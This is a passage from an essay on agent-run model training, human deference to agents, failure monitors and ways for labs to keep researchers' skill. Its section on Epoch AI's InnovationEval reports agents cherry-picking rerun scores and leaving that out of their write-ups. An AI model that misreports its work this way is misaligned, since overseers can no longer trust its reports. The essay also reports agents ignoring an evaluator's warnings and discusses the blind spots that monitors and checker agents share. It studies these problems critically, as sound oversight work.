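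- give every farm the same weight, or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

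The participants chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance alone would have produced 50%. Call the two options A and B. People who agree with the agent 86% of the time choose A 86% of the time when it favours A, and 14% of the time when it favours B. The coin flip therefore shifted their choices by

$$0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

or 72 percentage points. The result is the same as if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions outright and the participants had made the other 28% without regard to its opinion.

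KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

On the final recommendation, the agent's lean made a difference of only 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that an agent can steer a conclusion through the steps leading up to it.

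When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A lab would therefore learn little by asking its researchers how much they rely on agents. *Everything but the Software* (2026), discussing the trial, points out that a record of approvals can't show that a person weighed the alternatives independently either.

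The size of the effect may not carry over to AI labs. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and used only one task and one model. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A senior researcher judging a familiar kind of training run might defer less.

Even without an instruction to favour a side, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If researchers across a lab use the same agent, they could all accept the same debatable choice, and a colleague who checked the work with that agent would not give an independent opinion.

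Following the agent may also be sensible. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The comparison group was probably tiny, since the researchers recruited 61 analysts and 50 used the agent. If the other 11 worked without AI, 55% means six analyses. It is also unclear whether analysts were randomly assigned to work without AI.

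### How deference and lost skill lead to the same missed fault

The trial measured deference, which means adopting an agent's choice in place of one's own judgement, knowingly or not. Someone who would have chosen well alone may still defer to an agent. The trial can't show that anyone had lost a skill, because it tested each person only once. Both options were also defensible, so a person's choice didn't show how skilled they were.

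In a training run, deference to an agent and lost skill could have the same result. Suppose the training loss shifts to a new level although nobody has changed the data, the pattern that Marin traced to poor shuffling. An agent reports that the shift is harmless. One researcher would have found the loss curve alone suspicious, but accepts the agent's explanation and lets the run continue. Another lets it continue because they no longer remember why such a shift matters.

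The numbers could match as well. Imagine a researcher who catches 70% of faults when working alone. The agent has missed some faults and called those runs healthy. If the researcher accepts its verdict 72% of the time and otherwise judges the run independently, the share of these faults that the researcher catches is

$$0.28 \times 0.70 \approx 0.20$$

A colleague who ignored the agent but had become so out of practice that they caught only 20% of faults would leave the same record. The 72% comes from choices between defensible options, and people may well be more willing to reject an agent's claim when it is wrong.

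They don't always reject it, though. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, half an hour with an agent on a task that a software company had used in hiring. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left, a gap stated in the instructions. Left to itself, the agent invented the missing answers from the same variables it then used to predict them, so the accuracy it reported, around 90% or more, was meaningless.

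Of the 20 solutions that people submitted, 11 had this fault. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the task in the time allowed. An experienced researcher ought to distrust an implausibly good score, so this task is closer to judging a training run than the farming decisions were. But Ma and colleagues compared a small number of people with different levels of expertise at one point in time, so they can't tell whether anyone's judgement had declined.

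They also found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's survey, in which more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

Researchers who accept an agent's verdict before forming their own opinion may also lose skill over time, because they get no feedback on their judgement.

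### Measuring detection directly

No known study has compared how well AI researchers detect faults in training runs before and after they hand the tuning to agents. The essay in The Transmitter describes a similar gap in science generally, where no study has followed scientists to see whether their thinking changes in ways they don't notice when they use AI in their own fields.

Such a test would not be hard to design. Ma and colleagues had participants evaluate a flawed notebook without AI after the main task, to separate their judgement from the agent's help. A lab could do the same with recordings of 60 training runs, 20 of which it knows to be faulty. Without an agent, researchers would look at each run's configuration and its curves up to a certain step, then say whether they would stop to investigate.

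The faulty runs should have problems that simple alarms miss, such as a small spike from which the loss never recovers. The healthy runs should include harmless oddities, such as a flat loss early in warmup, so that a researcher can't do well just by flagging everything unusual.

Suppose that a researcher flags 14 of the 20 faulty runs (hits) and 8 of the 40 healthy ones (false alarms). The hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. The signal-detection model that Gan and Gan used combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, usually written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime":

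$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.70) - \Phi^{-1}(0.20) \approx 0.524 - (-0.842) \approx 1.37$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a number of standard deviations. Someone who flagged healthy and faulty runs equally often would score zero.

Counting only hits would be misleading, because people can become more or less willing to raise an alarm without any change in skill. The table compares the first test with two possible results six months later.

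| | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 40 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 14 | 8 | 1.37 |
| Later, less able to tell the runs apart | 10 | 8 | 0.84 |
| Later, more reluctant to raise an alarm | 10 | 3 | 1.44 |

In both later results the researcher misses half of the faults, but only the 0.84 suggests a loss of skill.

The second test needs new runs of similar difficulty, since people might remember the old ones. It also needs a comparison group that has kept tuning by hand. Suppose that both groups average 1.37 at first. Six months later the hand-tuners average 1.47, perhaps because they have got used to the test, and those who delegated average 0.97. The best estimate of the loss from delegation is then 0.5, the gap between the groups, rather than 0.4, the fall in the second group's own score. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, someone who scores 1.47 catches about 74% of faults,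 and someone who scores 0.97 catches about 55%.

One person's score would not settle much. With 60 runs, a $d'$ of 1.37 has a standard error of about 0.37, and the change between two such tests has one of about 0.52. The drop from 1.37 to 0.84 in the table could therefore easily be chance. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average changes is about

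$$0.52 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 0.17$$

if everyone in a group changes by the same amount, and larger if they don't. That is precise enough to detect a loss of 0.5. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.2 would take more than 100 people in each group, which few labs could spare.

The lab could measure deference by showing researchers another set of runs, each with an agent's verdict, and making some of the verdicts wrong on purpose. Researchers are deferring if they judge runs as well as before on their own but miss faults when the agent's verdict is "healthy". The lab should also ask them what they would check next, because the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study nearly always noticed a failed instrument but often did not investigate it.

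People who know that many of the runs are faulty will look harder than they normally do at work, so the test would measure what they can detect rather than what they usually notice. It would take fairly little staff time. At three minutes per run, testing 40 people twice on the basic set takes 240 hours.

The comparison group would be harder to arrange. The lab would have to randomly choose who keeps tuning by hand for six months, and those people might get less done. If researchers chose for themselves, the ones who enjoy studying curves might keep tuning, and they might have kept their skill anyway. A lab that has already handed tuning to agents can no longer measure its researchers beforehand. It could still test them now, have a random half go back to tuning by hand, and see whether that half improves more than the rest.

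## Can agents and automatic monitors notice the anomalies instead?

Agents can find the cause of many training failures once something has visibly broken, but no monitor tested so far reliably warns that a run is about to fail. If software could do both as well as an experienced researcher, a lab would lose little when its researchers' intuition faded. Most of the evidence comes from real training runs, but almost none of it compares agents with people.

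### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Zhao and colleagues tested how well software can predict the course of a training run. Their 682 runs include 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly from well-documented projects, and 232 "community" runs that 184 users posted on Hugging Face. The forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, the configuration, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code. It predicts the curve at eight later points, the last at the end of the run.

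Losses and rewards have different scales, so the errors on different runs can't simply be averaged. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the forecaster's average error on each run, $e_i$, by the error from repeating the last value it had seen, $b_i$. The skill score over $n$ runs is

$$S = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e_i}{b_i}\right)$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose a forecaster has a quarter of the baseline's error on one run and one and a half times its error on another. Then $S = 1 - \sqrt{0.25 \times 1.5} \approx 0.39$. (For the overall score, they also give each group of runs equal weight, so that a large project doesn't dominate.)

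One study compared 11 language models with 8 other forecasters. The best curve fitter was usually LC-PFN, a small network that was trained on artificial learning curves and takes only numbers as input.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
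| Community runs (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A program given no information about the experiment forecasts pretraining curves about as well as the best language models do, so a good forecast of these curves is weak evidence of understanding. Information about the experiment helped when the early curve was misleading. Giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the configuration, description and code together cut its error by about a third on pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, but raised its error by about a third on the other pretraining runs.

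The low scores on community runs are mostly due to sparse, noisy logs. Those logs had about 7 measurements in each 2% of a run, compared with 59 in the other logs. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better logs to match and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap in how predictable the curves were. A person reading the community logs would lack the same information.

Another experiment is closer to how a researcher decides whether a change deserves a run. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, using three learning rates, two lengths for the final learning-rate decay, and six random seeds. They trained each combination with and without a code change that froze the model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) from step 150. The forecasters saw only a part of the curve from before the change took effect.

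Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when told about the change, picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time. But all 36 pairs test the same change, and many researchers would guess that freezing part of a model early makes it worse. The size of the effect is harder to guess, but GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the loss would rise by 0.098, close to the actual rise of 0.116.

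Experience with similar runs helped too. GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39% when it could also see the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726. The error fell by 10% when the database had only 17 runs, and by 3% when the three runs were chosen at random, but either of these drops could have been chance. Researchers build up this kind of experience over years, but a lab can store it. Using it doesn't require a language model, since a curve fitter given the same three runs and their settings scored 0.82, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a programming environment and a search tool added little.

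### Warning that a run will fail

To test early warnings, Zhao and colleagues matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy ones from the same source. A run counted as failed if its KL divergence blew up, its reward collapsed, its loss jumped and never recovered, or its metrics became infinite or undefined. Each monitor received a stretch covering 10% of the run and estimated the probability of failure.

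They scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. When the stretch ended 2% of the run's length before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73. When it ended 10% before, their scores were 0.61 and 0.67, respectively. In a 30-day run, 2% is about 14 hours and 10% is three days.

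A lab also has to decide how high the risk must be before it acts. In a second test, the monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds to allow false alarms on one healthy run in five.

| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Rule for loss spikes | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% |
| Rule for the gradient norm | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
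| Boosted trees | 41% |

Boosted trees are a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, applied here to statistics of the curves. With 100 failures, the method's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 51%. Stopping one run in five at random would catch 20% of failures, so the rule for loss spikes was no better than chance.

A threshold on the KL divergence caught 51% of the failures. Zhao and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because a KL criterion had defined 38 of the 100 failures. It is a sensible alarm for a lab worried about that kind of failure, but its score doesn't show that it can anticipate other kinds.

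These rates look worse once healthy runs outnumber failing ones, as they usually do. Suppose that 10 of a lab's next 100 runs will fail. The boosted trees would catch about 4 of them and raise false alarms on 18 of the 90 healthy runs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.41 \times 10}{0.41 \times 10 + 0.20 \times 90} \approx 0.19$$

If only 2 runs in 100 were going to fail, about one alarm in 25 would be real.

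Stopping every flagged run automatically would therefore be a bad policy. In the test, the boosted trees saved an average of 20% of each failing run's computing budget, which comes to 2 full runs' worth in this example. But the lab would have used about 3 runs' worth of computing on the 18 healthy runs it abandoned, and it would never get their results.

Pausing the flagged runs makes more sense. Someone could review all 22 in 11 hours, at half an hour each. But that person, or another program, would have to tell the 4 failing runs from the 18 healthy ones, which takes the skill that researchers may be losing. The other 6 failing runs would not trigger an alarm.

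Would experienced researchers do better? Nobody knows, because Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes no human forecasters. The boosted trees' results correspond to a sensitivity of

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.41) - \Phi^{-1}(0.20) \approx 0.61$$

and GPT-5.6 Sol's to about 0.48. If a lab gave the same recordings to its researchers and they also scored about 0.6, it would have little reason to preserve their ability to read these curves.

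People may score poorly too if the logs contain little warning. Adding a language model's estimate to the numerical statistics barely improved the predictions, which suggests the models extracted little from the logs beyond what was in the statistics. Zhao and colleagues think better warnings may be in the data, the model's outputs, the gradients and the checkpoints, which researchers would look at next.

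*SIGMA* (2025), a report from Microsoft Research, supports this. It describes training a model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 processors of a new type. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. An earlier version had collapsed, and the team compared its parameters with those of four open models. In the open models, the experts' parameters generally grew larger from the first layers to the last, but in the collapsed model, those in the middle layers were much smaller than the rest.

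When the team checked for this pattern in a later run, it found a problem at step 6,000, long before the model would have collapsed at step 30,000. In an earlier failure, caused by badly chosen starting values, the team had lost 15 days of training and spent 14 days finding the problem. One collapsed model is weak evidence for a general rule, but a new measurement gave far more warning here than the loss curve did. People had to think of comparing the layers, but a program can now do it for every run.

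Zhao and colleagues' test also leaves out silent failures, where a run produces a worse model while its curves stay normal. All 100 failures in the test eventually showed up in the logged metrics, so the results can't show whether a monitor would notice a silent one.

### Finding the cause after something breaks

Agents do better when the failure is already obvious. In the case from Anthropic where an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Nobody needed a trained eye to notice the crash, and Claude could test each guess by changing one setting. Anthropic chose this case as an example of its most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks, as judged by another Claude model, had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

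Communication failures are harder, because the error message usually appears far from the cause. When thousands of processors train a model together, they must all join the same exchanges of data in the same order. If one of them never arrives, the others wait until a watchdog program stops the job. In Meta's experience, finding the cause typically takes hours or days, sometimes weeks. Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, describe how Meta's engineers use an agent for this:

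1. The agent groups the processors by how far each had got. For example, most may be waiting at exchange 812, a few at 811, and one may have stopped joining exchanges altogether.
2. It works backwards to the earliest point at which the groups differ.
3. It reads the code that was running there and looks for a condition that can differ between processors. One processor might have decided to end a training step early without telling the others.
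4. It suggests two or three checks that would confirm the explanation.

Engineers then verify the cause and write the fix. Before agents, a few people at Meta became experts in this kind of debugging, while everyone else lost days relearning it whenever a job failed. So most people's skills were already decaying between failures, and the agent spares them the relearning. But Liu and colleagues illustrate the workflow with a generic example and don't report how often the agent is right.

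*SIGMA* describes a case from July 2025, when a job on 2,048 processors stopped because its loss had become undefined. The error had spread so fast that the team running it couldn't tell where it had started. One agent proposed explanations, a second wrote code to test them, and a third judged the results and sent the first back to look again. The second agent relied on two regularities of training: healthy machines doing the same work produce similar measurements, and each machine should behave as it did in earlier healthy runs. The agents first suspected seven machines, then settled on one. The team confirmed the diagnosis by removing that machine.

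Engineers were still using this system as an offline aid when *SIGMA* was published, and the report describes only two cases. Simpler automation had already taken over most of the routine work on the same machines. The platform resolved 43% of hardware failures without human help in March 2025 and 98% in July. Average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes.

All three kinds of diagnosis began after jobs had stopped. Agents investigate patiently, but the evidence that they notice trouble early is weak. Their weakness seems roughly the opposite of that of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied, who noticed faults but often did not investigate them.

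Anthropic's test also concerns investigations that were already under way. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview proposed the better step 64% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, and the Claude model that judged the answers may also favour the kind of step Claude would take. The trend across models is more informative because they all faced the same moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, proposed the better step 51% of the time.

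### Can a lab rely on what the agent reports?

An agent that tunes a model usually also writes the account of how the run went. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested these accounts along with the agents' ability to do research. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Owen reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the published method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

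Both models nevertheless reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best scores. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best of them will on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only the best score can make a useless method look good. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves.

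A reader of the write-up would have to suspect that the gain was too small to trust, or look through the logs, to catch this. Epoch AI tested two models on one task, which can't show how common the problem is. But both models would have misled a lab whose researchers read only summaries.

Agents can also see that an approach is failing and still continue with it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,338 attempts by agents to improve small language models through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Each agent had ten hours and one processor. The researchers separated changes in strategy, such as a different training algorithm or source of data, from changes in execution, such as a new learning rate or a bug fix.

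Agents were good at execution and on average improved the model on every benchmark. But they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training run to the next. Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set of added parameters. Even on a difficult mathematics test where scores stayed near zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of steps.

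Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a second agent to evaluate its results. The main agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On one task, the evaluator kept recommending reinforcement learning, and the main agent noted in its journal that fine-tuning had stopped helping. The main agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it. When a person told the agent partway through to switch strategy, the final score was up to 17 points higher than when the agent continued alone with the same remaining budget.

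The agents could carry out another strategy and had evidence against the current one, but they didn't switch on their own. A person with a feel for training can tell them to switch in one sentence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar behaviour in open-ended projects. Agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings, and neither of the two agents fundamentally changed its approach after the first day.

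Better design may correct some of this. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that collects possible methods from the research literature, then has a planning agent choose among them. The system changed strategy in 37.5% of steps, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code in the same tests. This shows that agents need not stay with their first idea, though a higher rate isn't necessarily better, since an agent can also abandon a good strategy too soon.

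### Programmers stopped managing memory

The best argument that human intuition won't be needed is an analogy with memory management in programming. In languages such as C, programmers have to reserve memory for their data and release it afterwards. Forgetting to release it can make the program run out of memory, and releasing it too early may corrupt the data. Avoiding these mistakes used to be a basic part of the job. In Python and Java, a garbage collector releases memory automatically. Many programmers now have never managed memory by hand, and they write larger and more useful programs because they don't have to. A few specialists keep the skill for the systems that need it. Perhaps most AI researchers will likewise be able to stop thinking about learning rates and loss curves.

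Researchers have already forgotten some tuning skills without harm, such as how to choose AdamW's settings or how far to lower the learning rate for a wider model. Agents also only need to be better than the people they replace, and people tuning by hand have made serious mistakes. Marin left out QK-Norm, and contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun didn't notice that a window-size setting was being ignored until an agent system found the problem.

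Models may also be able to learn much of a researcher's intuition from records. Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on fewer than a thousand logged runs, using about one GPU-hour, and it matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves. When predicting rewards, however, none of the models they trained this way did better on the test runs than repeating the last value. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" might be another ability, like explaining jokes, that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

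The analogy to memory management applied literally to the *SIGMA* team. Its training was slower than it should have been, and advice from language models, rather than from a veteran programmer, led the team to two causes it had not known about. One was Python's garbage collector, which ran at different times on different processors. Because all the processors have to finish a step together, each pause could hold up the rest. The team switched off automatic collection and ran it everywhere at fixed intervals. Once the team had fixed both causes, average speed rose from 85% to 98% of the peak.

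### What would show that the agent is wrong?

The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking whether the automation works. Engineers can check a garbage collector against the precise rule that it must never release memory the program can still reach. They can check a compiler against the language's definition, which determines what the finished program should do. A training run has no such specification, so nobody can look up the correct loss curve for a new architecture, or how good the finished model would have been without a fault.

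Some parts of training do have something like a specification. Foreman's team requires updated software to reproduce 50 training steps exactly. The *SIGMA* team ran each component of its model on both the new processors and an established type, and treated any similarity below 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect match) as a fault. This exposed errors in several components before the long run began. Programmers' experience with memory is a good guide for this kind of work, which a lab can delegate without keeping many people who could do it by hand.

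A lab might try to make up for the missing specification by having a second agent check the first. This works only as far as the two make different mistakes. The probability that a fault gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

If two agents each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. But if the second agent misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed, 16% get past both, so adding the second agent helps very little. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often agents miss the same faults in training runs.

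There are reasons to expect a large overlap between what an agent misses and what its checker misses. Two copies of a model have learned from the same data and tend to make the same choices. If the checker reads the first agent's summary rather than the logs, it also misses whatever the summary left out, such as Fable 5's reruns. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, points out that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. A model could therefore pass on a blind spot to the successor that later checks its runs.

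People share blind spots too, as the ignored speedrun setting shows, and they often defer to an agent's verdict. A checker from another company might share fewer of the first agent's blind spots than a colleague who has read the same summary. Lim and colleagues' evaluator also complicates the objection, because it recognised that the strategy was failing even though it belonged to the same system as the agent that persisted with it. The check failed because the main agent could ignore it. A lab could fix that by sending the evaluator's warnings to a person, or by stopping the run until someone had answered them.

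Whether a lab can do without human intuition therefore depends on whether it can test the agent's conclusions. If Claude had been wrong to blame a debugging flag for the crashes, they would have continued without the flag. When the *SIGMA* agents blamed a machine, the team could remove it and see whether the problem stopped. A lab can also check short experiments on small models by repeating them with new random seeds. In all these cases, it makes little difference whether the person in charge has ever tuned a model, because they can tell from the result whether the agent was right.

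Ordinary pretraining curves are a middle case. Software forecasts them fairly well, and does better with a good database of past runs. But if a run uses a new architecture or number format, the database may contain no close match. Experienced researchers' expectations may also be out of date, and neither they nor the agents have shown that they can predict how such a run will go.

Intuition is most valuable when no quick test exists and the curves look acceptable, as with Marin's unexplained shift in training loss. An agent could have called the shift harmless and pointed to the steady loss on held-out text, but the team had reason to look further because they remembered earlier runs.

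## How can a lab maintain the skill?

Regular practice is the best-supported way to keep the skill. Researchers can tune small runs by hand, or work through recordings of failed ones, before their knowledge fades. The evidence comes from plant operators, pilots and students, and no AI lab appears to have tested this kind of practice on its researchers. Records and well-designed agents can also help, but a lab that only writes its knowledge down will probably preserve it better in its agents than in its staff.

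### Tuning some runs by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In the simplest version for an AI lab, each researcher would spend half a day every two weeks working without an agent, choosing the settings for a small model, launching the run, watching it and explaining what went wrong. Ten five-minute runs like those in Karpathy's loop take less than an hour on one processor. They cover only the start of training, so some sessions should end with a run that continues overnight. The main drawback is the time required, about 100 hours a year per researcher, or 5% of working time.

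In experiments with simulated process plants, refresher sessions helped people retain a start-up procedure. This is the best evidence for scheduled practice, although following a fixed procedure is simpler than diagnosing a training run.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends something similar for pilots. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time. The captain decides when, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

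Nobody has that evidence for tuning either. People lose half of the accuracy they gained on physical tasks after about 6.5 months. This suggests that one practice session a year is too few, but it doesn't show whether people need one every two weeks. A lab still has a better case than an airline for a fixed schedule, because a small practice run doesn't put passengers at risk. Voluntary practice also seems rare. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

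The sessions should include diagnosing faults as well as choosing settings. For example, a colleague could secretly break something in the code before a session. An FAA working group cites a study by Casner and colleagues as showing that cognitive skills such as recognising failures erode quickly without practice. The study can't show that much, but the 1971 flying experiment points the same way.

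Researchers could also practise on live runs. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engines. Partway through the second session, some had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. Later researchers credit such handbacks with making people better at monitoring automation, though this concerns attention over an hour or two rather than skill over years.

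The person responsible for a large run could read its curves each morning and write down an assessment before opening the agent's report. The automatic alarms would stay on, and the researcher would not change the run just for practice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is similarly careful about practice on working flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it asks airlines to define when pilots may fly by hand and to check their flight data for any loss of precision.

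### Replaying runs that failed

Large runs fail too rarely for anyone to learn mainly from live failures, but a lab can replay its old ones. Software would show the researcher an archived run one section at a time. After each section, the researcher would decide whether to continue, pause or go back to a checkpoint, and could ask for more measurements, such as the loss on held-out text.

Revealing the loss curve gradually matters because anyone who sees the whole curve at once already knows whether it recovered from its spike. Bainbridge noted that simple pictures can train people to spot some faults, but only those visible in a steady display. Faults that appear as changes over time need a simulator that also changes over time. But she thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Expensive, realistic simulators are needed to teach fast reactions, which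 training runs seldom require.

A recording can't normally show what would have happened if the team had acted differently. Marin's public records partly solve this, because the team tried several repairs from the same checkpoint at step 80,000. A trainee could choose to rebuild the optimizer's internal state, switch optimizers or add QK-Norm, and then see what happened.

The team also ran the last phase of training twice from step 160,000. The second time, it replaced both the poor shuffle and the contaminated mathematics data, and the score on GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 69.1. A trainee asked which change caused the improvement should answer that the comparison can't separate the two.

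Researchers who have read Marin's account know the answers, so a lab also needs cases of its own. It could train small models with planted faults, such as identical random seeds on every processor or a setting that the code never receives. If preparing a case takes a day and ten researchers spend an hour on each, twelve cases a year would take about 220 hours of staff time.

Labs should plant faults in recordings and practice runs rather than in real training runs. Bainbridge warned against making real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

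She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Simulator training therefore has to teach general strategies rather than a response to each known problem. For training runs, these might include finding the first step where a run departs from a comparable healthy one, checking that the code used the settings in the configuration, and looking for a measurement for which two explanations predict different results. Checking the settings would have saved Forgather's developers months of testing theories about word positions.

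Practice with puzzling instrument readings didn't seem to help the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to doubt that similar practice would help researchers. The reason may be that it covered only a few familiar failures. A lab should therefore never give a researcher the same case twice, and should mix in healthy runs with odd-looking curves. It should also grade what the researcher chose to check, not just whether the final diagnosis was right. No AI lab appears to have described training of this kind.

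### Predicting runs and keeping score

In a forecasting exercise, researchers write down what they expect a run to do before they see the results. Marin already asks for part of this. Each of its experiments starts with a public page that describes the planned change, the measurements and a prediction, which "serves as a preregistration". The contributor then does a tiny trial run, and a colleague reviews it along with the estimated cost of the full experiment. The results go on the same page. But the prediction can be as loose as "optimizer A will be faster", and the guidelines don't mention scoring it.

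Marin also predicted the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series to within 0.2%, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page about one model in the series. The prediction took 300 times less computing than the run itself. It came from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller models, so it didn't test any researcher's intuition.

The following exercise would test intuition. It is designed for ten researchers who meet for 45 minutes every two weeks, or 24 times a year.

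1. A coordinator picks six finished runs that nobody in the group has seen, from the lab's archive or from the public collection that Zhao and colleagues released. Some should have failed. Two of the six should form a pair that differs in a single setting.
2. The group sees each run's configuration, a short description and the first 20% of its curve.
3. Each person privately writes a forecast of the final value, a range that should contain it with 80% probability, the chance that the run fails, and a one-sentence reason. For the pair, they also say which run will finish ahead and by how much. Nobody may use an agent.
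4. The coordinator reveals the rest of the curves, and a script scores the forecasts.
5. The group discusses the worst misses and looks for signs that someone could have noticed.

The forecasts take about four minutes per run, which leaves about 20 minutes for the results. This invented example shows one person's record for one run:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Pretraining, 1 billion parameters, shown up to 20% |
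| Last visible loss | 3.20 |
| Forecast of final loss | 2.90, with a range of 2.80 to 3.05 |
| Chance of failure | 5% |
| Reason | The loss should fall faster once the learning rate starts to drop |
| Actual final loss | 2.84 |
| Error compared with repeating the last value | 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17 |

The ratio in the last row becomes erratic when a curve barely moves, because even a tiny error is then many times the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues scored only the 133 of their 150 reinforcement-learning runs whose curves moved after the visible part. They also found a standard deviation of 0.006 in final loss among models that differed only in their random seed, so differences of that size between two forecasts are not meaningful.

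The ranges show whether people know how much they know. In a year, each person would forecast 144 runs. If their ranges are honest, about 80% should contain the actual value, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{144}} \approx 0.033$$

Someone whose ranges contain only 65% of the results is clearly overconfident.

A good average score would be weak evidence of skill by itself, because a curve fitter can forecast pretraining losses well without any information about the experiment. The pair is a better test because the researcher has to know what the changed setting does. The coordinator could sometimes replace it with Zhao and colleagues' task of matching two curves to their settings. Of the nine language models tested on that task, the strongest were right 82–86% of the time and three did no better than guessing. The lab could compare its staff's results with theirs.

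The exercise would take 180 hours of researchers' time a year, plus 48 if the coordinator needs two hours to prepare each session. That is about 1% of the team's time.

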